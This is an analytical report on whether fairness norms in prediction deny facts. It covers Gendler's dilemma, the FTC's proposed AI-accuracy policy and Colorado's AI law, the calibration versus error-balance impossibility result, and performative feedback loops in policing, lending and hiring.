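# Does performativity rescue or undercut the claim that fairness norms deny facts?

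## What does it mean to say that fairness norms deny facts?

A fairness norm is a moral or legal rule against disadvantaging people by group membership. It may govern what people believe, what information they use, or what outcomes they bring about. Banks, courts, insurers and hospitals rely on statistical predictions of who will default, reoffend, file a claim or fall ill. Groups differ in how often these things happen, and accurate predictions reflect those differences. Some critics conclude that fairness norms require people or machines to deny, ignore or misstate facts about groups, a claim this report calls "the charge".

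One reply appeals to performativity, in which using a prediction changes the outcome it predicts or the data people use to judge the prediction. For example, a lender who expects a borrower to default, and so raises the interest rate, makes default more likely. If predictions help create group differences in this way, the critics are appealing to facts that the predictors partly made. The strength of this reply depends on how much of a given difference arises this way and on what fairness norms require.

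### Gendler's dilemma

The most careful philosophical version of the charge comes from Gendler (2011), who shares the aims of fairness norms. *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* begins with a standard error of reasoning, neglect of the base rate. A base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, such as the share of borrowers who default. In an example Gendler takes from a CIA manual, a pilot reports that the fighter that attacked at twilight was Cambodian. In tests the pilot identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. Over 100 encounters, the pilot will correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian planes and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian ones. So a report of "Cambodian" is right in 12 cases out of 29, or 41%. Most people put the figure well over 50%, and many put it near 80%, because they ignore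 how rare Cambodian planes are.

Gendler then turns to a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin gave in 1995 at the Cosmos Club in Washington. A woman there handed Franklin her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few black members, and nearly all of its attendants were black. The woman plainly did something wrong, but she did not neglect the base rate. (The attendants wore uniforms and Franklin wore a suit, so she may have reasoned badly in another way. Gendler grants that the case is more complicated than it first looks.)

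Experimental evidence also suggests that people avoid such base rates. Gendler draws on work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, who asked participants whether an insurer might charge more in riskier neighbourhoods. Most accepted the practice until they learned that risk correlated with a neighbourhood's racial mix. Many then rejected it, especially liberals. Tetlock's group called such figures "forbidden base rates", and Gendler counts the reaction as self-censorship with an epistemic drawback. The reaction doesn't quite establish this, because participants were judging the use of the figures to set prices, and one can reject the price without doubting the risk. Gendler also accepts that someone concerned with equity could take the figures into account and then discount them.

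Gendler's dilemma concerns crime. She argues that anyone with accurate knowledge of American crime statistics knows that the rates of some offences differ between racial groups. People who refuse to absorb this are neglecting a base rate, while those who absorb it should rationally adjust their expectations, and also acquire automatic associations that they reject on reflection and must make an effort to suppress. As long as the rates differ, she argues, a perfectly rational person will behave differently toward members of different races. She concludes that where race structures a society, people apparently cannot be "both rational and equitable".

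The argument requires only that the differences exist, not that they are innate or deserved, which makes it harder to answer than the cruder versions. Gendler attributes the differences to the country's legacy of racial injustice.

### The executive order and the FTC

The charge also appears in federal policy. In July 2025, Executive Order 14319 barred federal agencies from buying AI models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which applied the same complaint to state laws. It singled out Colorado's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act, the first comprehensive state law on AI, which required companies to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy And Preemption Of State AI* quotes the order's claim that such a law could "force AI models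 to produce false results". The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of their models.

The FTC responded on July 1, 2026 with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The Commission argues that consumers reasonably expect accuracy because companies sell AI systems as tools that give the best answer they can. A company that quietly steers its system toward some other goal therefore deceives consumers, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Prominent disclosure of the other goal can cure the deception, and ordinary errors do not count as deception. The Commission gives the example of a developer who trains a model to correct "historical injustices"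 in the facts. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that the Commission reads Colorado's law as requiring companies to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impact, meaning a worse result for a protected group regardless of intent.

In Gendler's account, honouring the norm leaves a person cognitively worse off. The FTC's theory goes further, because it implies that a company that honours the norm may be putting out falsehoods.

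The law that the order attacked never took effect. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes its replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and states that Colorado's existing discrimination law applies to automated decisions. From January 1, 2027, companies must give notice when an automated system materially influences an important decision, and people who receive an adverse decision may correct inaccurate personal data and ask for human review. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. The new law does not appear to order anyone to produce a false result. The FTC nonetheless holds that it "poses many of the same concerns", because liability for discrimination pressures developers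 to alter what their models produce. This is a claim about incentives that evidence could support or refute.

The FTC's statement was still a proposal on November 29, 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described it as "a proposed agency statement". Colorado has adopted final rules, but Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the state cannot enforce the act until 14 days after a federal court rules on a motion from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is challenging the law.

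Many of the objections to the proposal are legal. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, doubts that the First Amendment lets the FTC use its powers over deception in this way, and the privacy group EPIC denies that the FTC can override state law at all. Some commenters are partly sympathetic. The libertarian Cato Institute shares the FTC's worry about Colorado's disparate impact standard but prefers education to regulation. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) finds a real consumer protection concern but thinks parts of the proposal depart from the agency's usual analysis. None of this settles the charge, because the FTC could lack the authority it asserts and still be right that the norms conflict with accuracy.

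Other objections do address the charge. The ACLU (2026) calls the choice between fairness and truth a false dichotomy because the data are often already skewed. It says that communities of color are overrepresented in criminal records, and that a model that learns from such records will produce inaccurate outputs. It also cites a LinkedIn algorithm that favoured male candidates because men hunted for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) likewise treats bias in the data as a source of error. It adds that the FTC cites no documented case in which compliance with a civil rights law deceived a consumer, and that the theory rests on the assumption that these systems predict human behaviour accurately. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue that accuracy has a clear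 meaning for a medical classifier with a known right answer, a much vaguer one in judging job applications, and none for a language model's behaviour as a whole.

These replies are good when the data or the target is defective. A screening tool that rejects Black tenants while approving white tenants with the same prospects, a case close to one the Lawyers' Committee raises, is inaccurate as well as unfair, so a norm that forbids it doesn't require denying any fact. But the replies don't address the harder case, where a conflict can remain even though the records are sound and the scores mean what they are supposed to mean.

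### The impossibility result

Calibration and error-rate balance are two properties that people want in a risk score. A score is calibrated if, in every group, people assigned a given risk have the outcome at that rate. It has error-rate balance if the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each equal across groups. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are classified as high risk. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who are classified as low risk.

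In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, had unequal error rates for Black and white defendants. Its developer replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan 2016) and *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova 2017) showed that both sides could be right, and that in general no score can meet both standards.

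Suppose a lender scores 1,000 borrowers in each of two groups. Every borrower gets a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and both scores are calibrated, so 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers default. High scorers pay a higher interest rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High scores (0.8) | 500, of whom 400 default | 200, of whom 160 default |
| Low scores (0.2) | 500, of whom 100 default | 800, of whom 160 default |
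| Base rate | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 320 / 1,000 = 32% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 680 = 5.9% |
| False negative rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 160 / 320 = 50% |

A high score indicates the same risk of default in both groups. Yet among borrowers who repay, one in five in group A has paid the higher rate, compared with one in seventeen in group B. Among those who default, one in five in group A got the lower rate, compared with half in group B. Nobody used group membership to calculate the score or tampered with a record.

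The proof takes a few lines. Kleinberg and his co-authors work with average scores instead of a high/low split. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of those who default and *y* the average score of those who repay. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate, so

*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, or equivalently *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*.

Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. Once *x* and *y* are fixed, the equation normally has one solution for *p*, so the two groups must have the same base rate. But if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, meaning every defaulter scores 1 and every repayer scores 0, any base rate satisfies the equation. So there are two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. Chouldechova's version, for a high/low label that must be right equally often in both groups, has the same two exceptions.

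With these results, we can say exactly what "false results" means. Suppose a new model gave group B the same error rates as group A, 20% for both defaulters and repayers. It would mark 256 of B's 320 defaulters and 136 of its 680 repayers as high risk. Of those 392 people, 65% default, so a score of 0.8 would be false for them. The lender could truthfully report 0.65 instead, but "high risk" would then mean a different probability of default in B than in A.

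Still, the theorem supports a narrower claim than the charge. Calibration is itself a fairness norm on many accounts, since it stops a lender from treating the same risk differently by group, and it does not conflict with accuracy. The conflict arises for norms that require balanced errors, and even those can constrain the lender's decisions without changing its beliefs. With the original scores, the lender could apply the higher rate to 338 of A's 500 high scorers, chosen at random, and to all of B's high scorers plus 65 of its low scorers. If the rate has no effect on default, the two error rates are then about 14% and 46% in each group. Every score stays true, but the decisions are much worse, and a critic could understandably say that the lender was acting as if it did not know the borrowers' risks.

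The objection that these systems cannot predict behaviour reliably does not weaken the critics' case against fairness norms, because the two properties conflict only when prediction is imperfect. Since default and reoffending cannot be predicted perfectly, only the other exception could remove the conflict.

### Why the origin of base rates matters

If the base rates were equal, the lender could have both properties, but this wouldn't be guaranteed, because a score may carry more information about one group than about another. With only two scores, equal base rates do guarantee it. At a base rate of 50%, group B would have 500 high scores and the same error rates as group A. The theorem takes the base rates as given, however they came about and whether or not the lender contributed to them.

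Gendler quotes a calculation, originally from Amy Farmer and Dek Terrell, about courts that aim only to reduce crime. If such courts require less evidence to convict members of a smaller group with a higher crime rate, total crime falls and more innocent members of that group go to prison. Farmer and Terrell estimated that removing the racial inequality in wrongful convictions would lead to about 1,900 more murders a year. Gendler remarks on the "quasi-rational self-perpetuation" of discrimination in this logic but calls the topic important but peripheral. It bears on the charge that fairness norms deny facts, because wrongful convictions enter the record as crimes by members of the group, and the record then appears to justify the lower standard of evidence.

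The first of the two positions on performativity holds that predictors help create the group differences they find. Based on what they expect, lenders set terms that make repayment easier or harder, employers decide whom to train, and police decide where to look. Where this happens, the base rate is partly a result of the policy it is used to justify, and the conflict between accuracy and fairness results from feedback. A different policy could make the base rates equal, which is the exception in the theorem. On this view, the critics are wrong to treat the conflict as a fixed limit on prediction, because the way predictions are used helps produce it.

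Defenders of the second position accept that feedback occurs but deny that it explains all the differences between groups. Before anyone scores them, groups of borrowers already differ in savings and income, and groups of patients in rates of disease. Some differences would therefore remain without feedback, and any difference is enough for the theorem to apply. On this view, performativity changes the argument only slightly.

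How much the margins matter depends on the numbers. Suppose feedback accounts for two-thirds of the 18-point gap between groups A and B, and that without it B's base rate would be 44% against A's 50%. Calibration then gives B 400 high scores, a false positive rate of 14% and a false negative rate of 27%. The conflict remains, but the difference in false negative rates has fallen from 30 points to 7. Each side could cite this case, one because most of the unfairness has gone and the other because the theorem still applies.

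So whether a fairness norm denies a fact depends on where the difference between groups comes from, and the same base rates, 50% and 32%, can have different origins. The difference may be a recording artifact, which arises from who is watched or tested, with no matching difference in conduct or condition. If the table is about reoffending, for example, half of each group might reoffend while the police detect every offence in group A but only 64% of those in group B. The records would then show 50% and 32%, and a score calibrated to them would underestimate reoffending in group B. A norm that requires a court to distrust that score denies no fact about conduct, so the charge fails in this case. The ACLU has this case in mind when it cites criminal records.

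Self-fulfilled disparities are real differences that exist because someone acted on predictions. In the lender example, suppose the higher interest rate itself causes 180 of the 400 defaults among A's 500 high scorers. On ordinary terms, 220 of them (44%) would have defaulted, and group A's base rate would have been 32%, the same as B's. Still, the 180 people did default, and anyone who denied their losses or the lender's would be wrong. A true statement therefore supports the claim that fairness norms deny facts, but it is no reason to keep charging the higher rate, because the higher rate made it true.

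The charge that fairness norms deny facts is strongest when disparities are independent, meaning that they would remain if the prediction were not used. Defenders of the second position call these disparities genuine, which does not imply that they are innate or just. Gendler explains American crime rates by past injustice, and those rates could still be independent of any court's risk score today. Since changing how the score is used would not remove an independent disparity, the remaining question is whether the norm requires anyone to disbelieve that the disparity exists, or only not to act on it in certain ways.

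Most real gaps are probably partly caused by predictions and partly independent of them, and the size of each part depends on which predictions one imagines removing. If a single bank stops using its score, the gap may hardly change, because its applicants still have credit histories shaped by other banks' scores. If every lender had stopped using scores a generation ago, the gap might be very different today.

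## How can using a prediction create the group difference it reports?

Acting on a prediction about a group can change what gets recorded, because police find more crime where they look for it. It can change who is in the sample, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. It can also change the outcome itself, when people do worse because someone expected them to.

### Patrols and police records

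Suppose that two districts, North and South, have 100 offences a year each. Police record an offence only when a patrol comes across it, so if a district has 60% of the patrols, they record 60 of its 100 offences. If North starts with 60% of the patrols, perhaps because of an old reputation, the first year's records show 60 offences in North and 40 in South. A force that allocates patrols by past records then sends 60% of them to North again, and the gap persists however many years of data it collects. If the force instead sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the next year's records show 100 offences in North and none in South.

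Defenders of profiling usually say that one group does offend more often. In *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, the law professor Harcourt (2003) accepts that premise for the sake of argument and asks what follows. He imagines a city with two million men aged 15 to 40, a quarter of them from a minority. The offending rate is 4.95% in the minority and 2.02% in the majority, so the minority makes up 45% of offenders. Police stop 150,000 of these men a year and jail those they catch.

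If the police stopped men at random, 45% of the new prisoners would come from the minority. Instead, they direct 45% of their stops at the minority because it commits 45% of the crime. As a result, 67% of the new prisoners come from the minority. The police have in effect counted the higher offending rate twice, once when they chose whom to stop and again when they counted whom they caught. The next year they take 67% as their estimate of the minority's share of crime, and the process repeats.

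| Year | Minority share of stops | Minority share of new prisoners | Minority offending rate at year's end | Majority offending rate at year's end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 66.8% | 4.65% | 2.06% |
| 2 | 66.8% | 82.0% | 4.09% | 2.14% |
| 3 | 82.0% | 89.7% | 3.46% | 2.25% |
| 4 | 89.7% | 93.0% | 2.90% | 2.38% |
| 5 | 93.0% | 94.2% | 2.46% | 2.52% |

Harcourt also assumes, in profiling's favour, that each extra prisoner means one fewer offender at large, so the offending rates change. By the end of the fifth year, the minority offends slightly less than the majority, yet it supplied 94% of that year's new prisoners. Harcourt calls this a ratchet effect.

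The police gain little in return. Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling* retells an example from Harcourt's later book, *Against Prediction* (2007), in which a minority makes up a fifth of a city's population and a quarter of its offenders. Directing 4,000 of 10,000 searches at the minority raises the number of successful searches from 640 to 680, while the minority's share of those caught rises from 25% to 47%.

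Harcourt's premise may also concede too much. In New York between January 1998 and March 1999, police made one arrest for every 9.5 African Americans they stopped and one for every 7.9 white people, so stops of African Americans turned up crime less often. He sets these figures aside because police who stop far too many people from one group will have a low success rate with that group even if its members offend more.

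*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a similar loop with chance added. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each recorded crime in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

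When the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls follows a beta distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn started with, not on the true crime rate. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the share usually settles between 50% and 70%. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every share is equally likely, so the officer's luck in the first few weeks largely decides which area looks dangerous.

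When the crime rates differ even slightly, the urn goes to an extreme. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If B holds a share *x* of the balls, its expected share of new balls is

0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)),

which is larger than *x* for every *x* between 0 and 1. B's share therefore tends to rise until it reaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues take it as the goal that patrols should match each area's share of crime, which would give B about 52% of them.

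Police also hear about crimes from the public, and these reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and residents report crime at the true rate, the paper's formula gives B a long-run share of about 54%. If reports carry only a tenth of the weight, the share is 62%. The distortion never quite disappears while the areas differ and discovered crimes count at all, because those crimes still depend on where the officer went. The assumption that residents report at the true rate is also generous, since reporting varies widely by type of crime and by area.

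The researchers ran the urn model with figures for Oakland, California. Police records showed 609 drug crimes in the busiest area and 7 in another chosen at random, a difference of a factor of 87. Estimates based on public health surveys put drug use in those areas at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, a difference of a factor of about 1.6. Some of that discrepancy may be legitimate, because drug use is not the same as drug dealing. Based on the survey estimates, the busiest area should have received 61% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them when the model counted only discovered crimes. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial system that forecasts crime from past incidents. Its forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the true rates.

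All these loops depend on police treating their own records as accurate. In *Against Judgment*, a review of Harcourt's book, Barnes (2008) objects that police could simply allow for the bias in their data. Ensign and colleagues show one way to do this. If police spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in the other, they can discard 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. In simulation, the urn then settled on the correct rates.

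Margalioth (2008), in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, adds that the police in Harcourt's model behave oddly. Harcourt assumes that policing deters no one, so a force that wanted as many arrests as possible would stop only the minority from the first day, rather than shift toward them gradually. According to Barnes, Harcourt later accepted that the ratchet does not fit a theory in which everyone acts rationally. These objections show that the loop requires a mistake, but the mistake can be easy to make. A program that learns from incident records will make it unless someone also gives it data on where the patrols went.

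### Loans that nobody makes

Although a police force can in principle go back and look at the district it neglected, a bank that refuses a loan can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are seen only for people who received a certain decision. Ensign and colleagues point out that employers learn only about the people they hire, and that courts and parole boards learn about reoffending only from prisoners they release.

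Suppose a lender breaks even when 20% of borrowers default, and that 10% would default in each of two groups, A and B. The lender makes ten loans to each group. One borrower in A defaults and three in B do. By chance alone, a group with a 10% default rate would have three or more defaults in ten loans about 7% of the time. The lender now estimates the risk at 10% for A and 30% for B, so it keeps lending to A and stops lending to B. After 1,000 more loans, it knows a great deal about A, but its estimate for B still rests on the original ten loans.

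If a lender is too optimistic about a group, further lending will correct the mistake. If the group's true default rate were 30% but only one of the first ten borrowers defaulted, the lender would keep lending, lose money and revise its estimate. So over time, when a lender is wrong about a group it refuses, it will tend to be too pessimistic. A more careful lender might make further loans to B to test its estimate, but it would expect to lose money on each one, and if the loans went well, its competitors could use what it had learned.

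In practice, lenders rarely refuse a whole group. A lender may approve the applicants from B who have long credit histories and steady jobs. When they repay, the lender confirms its belief that B's strongest applicants are safe but learns little about the rest. This selection also weakens the usual check on a score, because the lender can test calibration only on the loans it made. A score could pass that test for both groups and still be far too high for everyone the lender turned away.

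*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on performative prediction, describes how a lending model's decisions can leave only approved loans in the data for the next model. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) surveys similar results from economic models in which what a decision-maker learns depends on its earlier choices. In some of these models, lasting discrimination develops.

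A fairness norm that requires this lender to doubt its 30% figure for group B does not require it to deny a fact, because nobody has established that the figure is correct. But the missing data don't show that the figure is wrong, because the lender's files would look the same if 30% of group B really would default.

### Training, treatment and credit

In the cases so far, the groups' behaviour stayed the same but the evidence about it became misleading. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, describe a labour market where the evidence is good and employers' beliefs are true, but the groups differ only because employers believe they do.

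In their model employers decide whom to put in a demanding, better-paid job, using a test with a continuous range of results. A simpler version, with hiring and a pass/fail test, works in the same way:

1. Workers choose whether to train before they meet an employer. The cost of training varies from person to person and is spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.9 of the wage. A negative cost means that the person would train for its own sake.
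2. Workers take a test, which 80% of trained workers and 30% of untrained workers pass.
3. Employers see a worker's group and test result but not whether the worker trained. They gain as much from hiring a trained worker as they lose from hiring an untrained one, so they hire anyone whose odds of being trained are even or better.

Let *p* be the share of a group that employers believe is trained. Among those who pass, trained and untrained workers are equally common when 0.8*p* = 0.3(1 − *p*), or *p* = 3/11 (about 27%). Below that level, employers won't hire even people who pass. Among those who fail, they are equally common when 0.2*p* = 0.7(1 − *p*), or *p* = 7/9 (about 78%). Above that level, employers hire even people who fail.

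Workers compare the cost of training with what it adds to their chance of a job. If employers hire only those who pass, training raises that chance from 30% to 80%, a gain worth half the wage. The 60% of the group whose training costs no more than that then train. If employers hire nobody or everybody, training makes no difference, and only the 10% whose cost is zero or negative train.

| Share employers believe is trained | Whom they hire | What training adds to the chance of a job | Share who train |
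| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 27% | Nobody | Nothing | 10% |
| 27% to 78% | Those who pass | 50 points | 60% |
| Above 78% | Everybody | Nothing | 10% |

Two beliefs about how many people in a group are trained are self-confirming. If employers think 60% are trained, 60% will train, and if they think 10% are, 10% will. A belief that 90% are trained doesn't confirm itself, because employers then hire everybody, training falls to 10%, and employers hire nobody once they notice the drop. So two groups with the same costs, taking the same test, can settle at 60% and 10% only because employers began with different beliefs about them.

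The employers in this market make no error about the facts. They can confirm that 10% of one group is trained without hiring anyone from it, because 35% of its members pass the test, which is the pass rate of a group with 10% trained. Of those who pass, 23% are trained in this group and 80% in the other. An employer who treated a pass as equal evidence of training in both groups would misjudge the group with 10% trained, and a critic could fairly say that a norm requiring equal treatment of passes would require employers to ignore a fact.

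In the full model, employers set a higher test standard for the group they trust less instead of shutting it out. The higher standard makes training less worthwhile for that group, so fewer of its members train, which confirms the employers' belief. Coate and Loury prove that at least two self-confirming beliefs exist, apart from the belief that nobody is trained, whenever the reward for the job or the employers' gain from a good worker is large enough.

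They also show that both employers and workers do better under the more optimistic belief. In the simpler version, employers make a profit on the group at 60% and none on the group at 10%.

An employer who understood all this could do little to close the gap alone, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet. If one employer in a hundred started hiring people from the group at 10% who pass, training would add half a point to a worker's chance of a job, and the trained share would rise from 10% to 10.5%. That employer would still be hiring mostly untrained people. At least 35 of the hundred would have to change together before the trained share passed 27% and the policy became profitable. The gap is therefore self-fulfilled for the market as a whole, but an independent disparity for any single employer. Coate and Loury note that a single employer who decides on promotions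 within its own workforce is better placed, because it can try out different standards and see how its workers respond.

They built the model to study affirmative action, which in the model ends the low-training outcome under some conditions and entrenches it under others. *Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer, 2017) extends the idea to workers' beliefs about firms. Workers try to guess whether a firm has made the investments they would need to do well there, so either side's expectations can sustain a group difference. Computer scientists, including Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, have since used this kind of labour market as an example of performative prediction.

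A prediction can also change an outcome without anyone responding to incentives. Fybish and Susnjak discuss scores that estimate a patient's risk of death. When the score is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and offer only supportive care, and the patient then dies. Suppose that in each of two groups, 40% of patients with some condition die if doctors treat them and 90% die if they don't. A faulty model estimates the risk at 40% for group A and 70% for group B, and the hospital stops treatment when the estimate is above 60%. As a result, 40% of the patients in group A die and 90% of those in group B. Anyone who compared the estimates with the deaths would conclude that the model had underestimated B's risk, and retraining would raise its estimate for B to 90%.

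Credit can work in the same way. A bank that expects shops in some neighbourhood to fail refuses them the loans they need to get through a slow winter, so more of them close. A closed shop is visible to everyone, unlike a loan that was never made. It is recorded as a failure, which seems to confirm the bank's prediction.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

Feedback can also narrow or reverse a difference. Fybish and Susnjak contrast the mortality score with one that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. A high score leads the hospital to arrange follow-up care, which prevents the return. Suppose the risk is 20% in group A and 30% in group B, and the hospital offers follow-up care to any group above 25%. If the care halves the risk, B's rate falls to 15%, below A's. By acting on the prediction, the hospital has made it false and reversed the difference between the groups.

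The danger comes when the hospital retrains the model. In the new data, B is the safer group, so the hospital stops the follow-up care, and B's rate returns to 30%. The next retrained model flags B again. Someone who saw only the year when B's rate was low could conclude that B had never needed help.

In policing, recorded crime and actual crime can move in opposite directions. In the example of North and South, each district has 100 offences, and patrols at first detect half of them. The police then move some patrols from South to North. The extra patrols deter some people in North, so offences there fall to 80, but the police now detect 75% of those and record 60. In South they detect 40% of 100 offences and record 40. The records show 50% more crime in North than in South, although North has 20% less. A force that judged the policy by its records would think that it had chosen the right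 district and that crime there was getting worse.

Barnes summarises the main economic model of profiling, by John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd, which is also based on deterrence. In the model, police search whichever group of drivers is more likely to be carrying contraband. Those drivers then carry it less often, until a search is equally likely to find contraband in either group. Acting on the prediction therefore removes the difference in offending that justified it, although police may have to continue searching one group more often to prevent the difference from returning.

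A smaller gap is not always an improvement. In a review of *Against Prediction*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains how accurate profiling can increase crime overall. In the city, 8% of a minority of 200,000 and 6% of a majority of 800,000 offend. Suppose that profiling lowers the minority's rate to 7%, while the majority's rate rises to 6.5% because it is under less scrutiny. The gap shrinks from two points to half a point, but the city has 2,000 more offenders in total, because the minority has 2,000 fewer and the majority has 4,000 more.

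Harcourt knew of these opposing effects. He thought the ratchet would usually outweigh them where crime is common, police are few and nobody has a reliable measure of who offends, as with drug possession or carrying a gun. Offenders would also have to know whom the police were targeting in order to respond, and he doubted that most did. He allowed that an organised drug ring might well find out and switch to couriers who don't fit the profile. These are reasonable guesses about how people behave, but a different guess about deterrence would reverse the conclusion.

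### What the models leave open

Each of these models proves that feedback could create, widen or shrink a difference between groups, but not that it did so in any actual city or labour market. Harcourt similarly says in *Against Prediction* that data on police searches in the United States cannot settle precisely whether profiling produces a ratchet, because they don't measure how often each group offends or how offenders respond to policing.

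The labour market shows how hard the question can be to answer even with excellent data. In the group at 10%, the costs of training are spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.9 of the wage. In another group, 10% of people might train for its own sake while everyone else faces a cost above half the wage, perhaps because the local schools are poor. Employers would still find that 10% were trained and 35% passed the test, and they would still hire nobody. If employers began to hire those who pass, the trained share would rise to 60% in the first group and stay at 10% in the second. As long as they hire nobody, they cannot tell from their records which of the two groups they are dealing with.

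## If a prediction makes itself true, is the group difference still a fact?

Suppose again that lenders' surcharge for group A raises the group's default rate from 32% to 50%. A small credit union then opens in the town. Most of its applicants from group A already have surcharged loans from other lenders, so half of the group's applicants will default whatever the credit union charges for its own small loans. If it plans for the 32% default rate that group A would have in a market without the surcharge, it will get 50%. A norm that required the credit union to expect 32% would require it to believe something false.

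Critics of fairness norms can reasonably say that how the 50% figure came about makes no difference here. A man who developed lung disease after an advertisement persuaded him to smoke has the same disease as someone who started smoking for another reason, and his doctor needs to know about it.

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" tends to suggest a falsehood, partly because of how the sociologist Robert Merton defined it when he coined it in 1948. In his definition, people start with a false belief about their situation and act on it in a way that makes the "originally false conception come true". His example is a bank run. Depositors wrongly believe that a sound bank is insolvent, so they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails, which makes their belief true.

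King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a prediction as self-fulfilling if it comes true because of how people used it, dropping the requirement that the belief start out false. They call it transformative if the outcome would not have happened otherwise, and operative if something else would have caused the outcome anyway. For example, the prediction is operative if the surcharge made a borrower default in May, but she would have lost her job in June and defaulted then. Only transformative cases add to a group's base rate, so a self-fulfilled disparity consists entirely of them.

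Merton's bank example makes it easy to confuse two claims about lending. The forecast "Half of group A will default" was true when lenders made it, because they were about to add the surcharge. The claim "Half of group A would default on ordinary terms" was false then and is still false after the defaults, because defaults under the surcharge don't change how many people would have defaulted without it.

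It also matters whether the prediction is about an outcome or only the record of it. King and Mertens point out that a teacher who expects a pupil to succeed may set harder work, so that the pupil learns more, or may simply mark the pupil's essays generously, which raises the marks without improving the writing. Predictions of crime often work like generous marking, because extra patrols can make a forecast come true only in the police records. When that happens, the group difference the critic cites is just an artifact of how crime is recorded.

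### Errors without a warning

King and Mertens argue that when a prediction makes itself true, its truth hides any mistakes that went into it. They imagine a city whose police captains receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots, which an unnoticed software bug has made essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the hotspots. The officers record more crime there than in similar areas, so the forecasts look accurate. Another captain uses the forecasts only to share out the difficult shifts, without changing how heavily any area is patrolled. She finds no more crime in the hotspots than anywhere else and starts to question the forecasts. A third sends officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, records little crime there, and also learns that something is wrong.

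All three captains had equally worthless forecasts, and the one who acted on them in the usual way got no sign that they were wrong. King and Mertens trace her trouble to a "process mistake", treating something as independent of one's own activity when it isn't. She may repeat the mistake in retrospect by trusting the software more because of its good record. If the analysts also train the next version on her crime figures, the forecasts themselves will change too, as in the patrol loops described earlier.

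A well-known school experiment has the same structure. In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils were about to bloom intellectually. They had picked the pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later those pupils had gained more on an IQ test than the others. The predictions contained no information about the children and came true on average anyway. (The study is controversial, and King and Mertens cite a later review that warns against overstating such effects.)

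This undermines the inference from a good track record to a good predictor, though it doesn't make the captain's crime figures false. The critics often appeal to track records, but years of correct scores are weaker evidence when the people using the scores can affect the result. Anyone who compared the first captain's precinct with the second's would still find the bug, and King and Mertens accept that a controlled study, in which some people do not use the predictions, can expose it.

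### Predictors that retraining cannot correct

One might expect new data to correct a bad predictor eventually. Research on performative prediction gives a precise account of when it won't. Write *D*(*θ*) for the data that result when an institution uses model *θ*, and Risk(*θ*, *D*) for the model's average error on data *D*. A model *θ*\* is performatively stable if

Risk(*θ*\*, *D*(*θ*\*)) ≤ Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*\*)) for every alternative *θ*.

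A stable model fits the data its own use produces at least as well as any other model would, so retraining does not change it. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers, where people never hear anything that challenges their beliefs.

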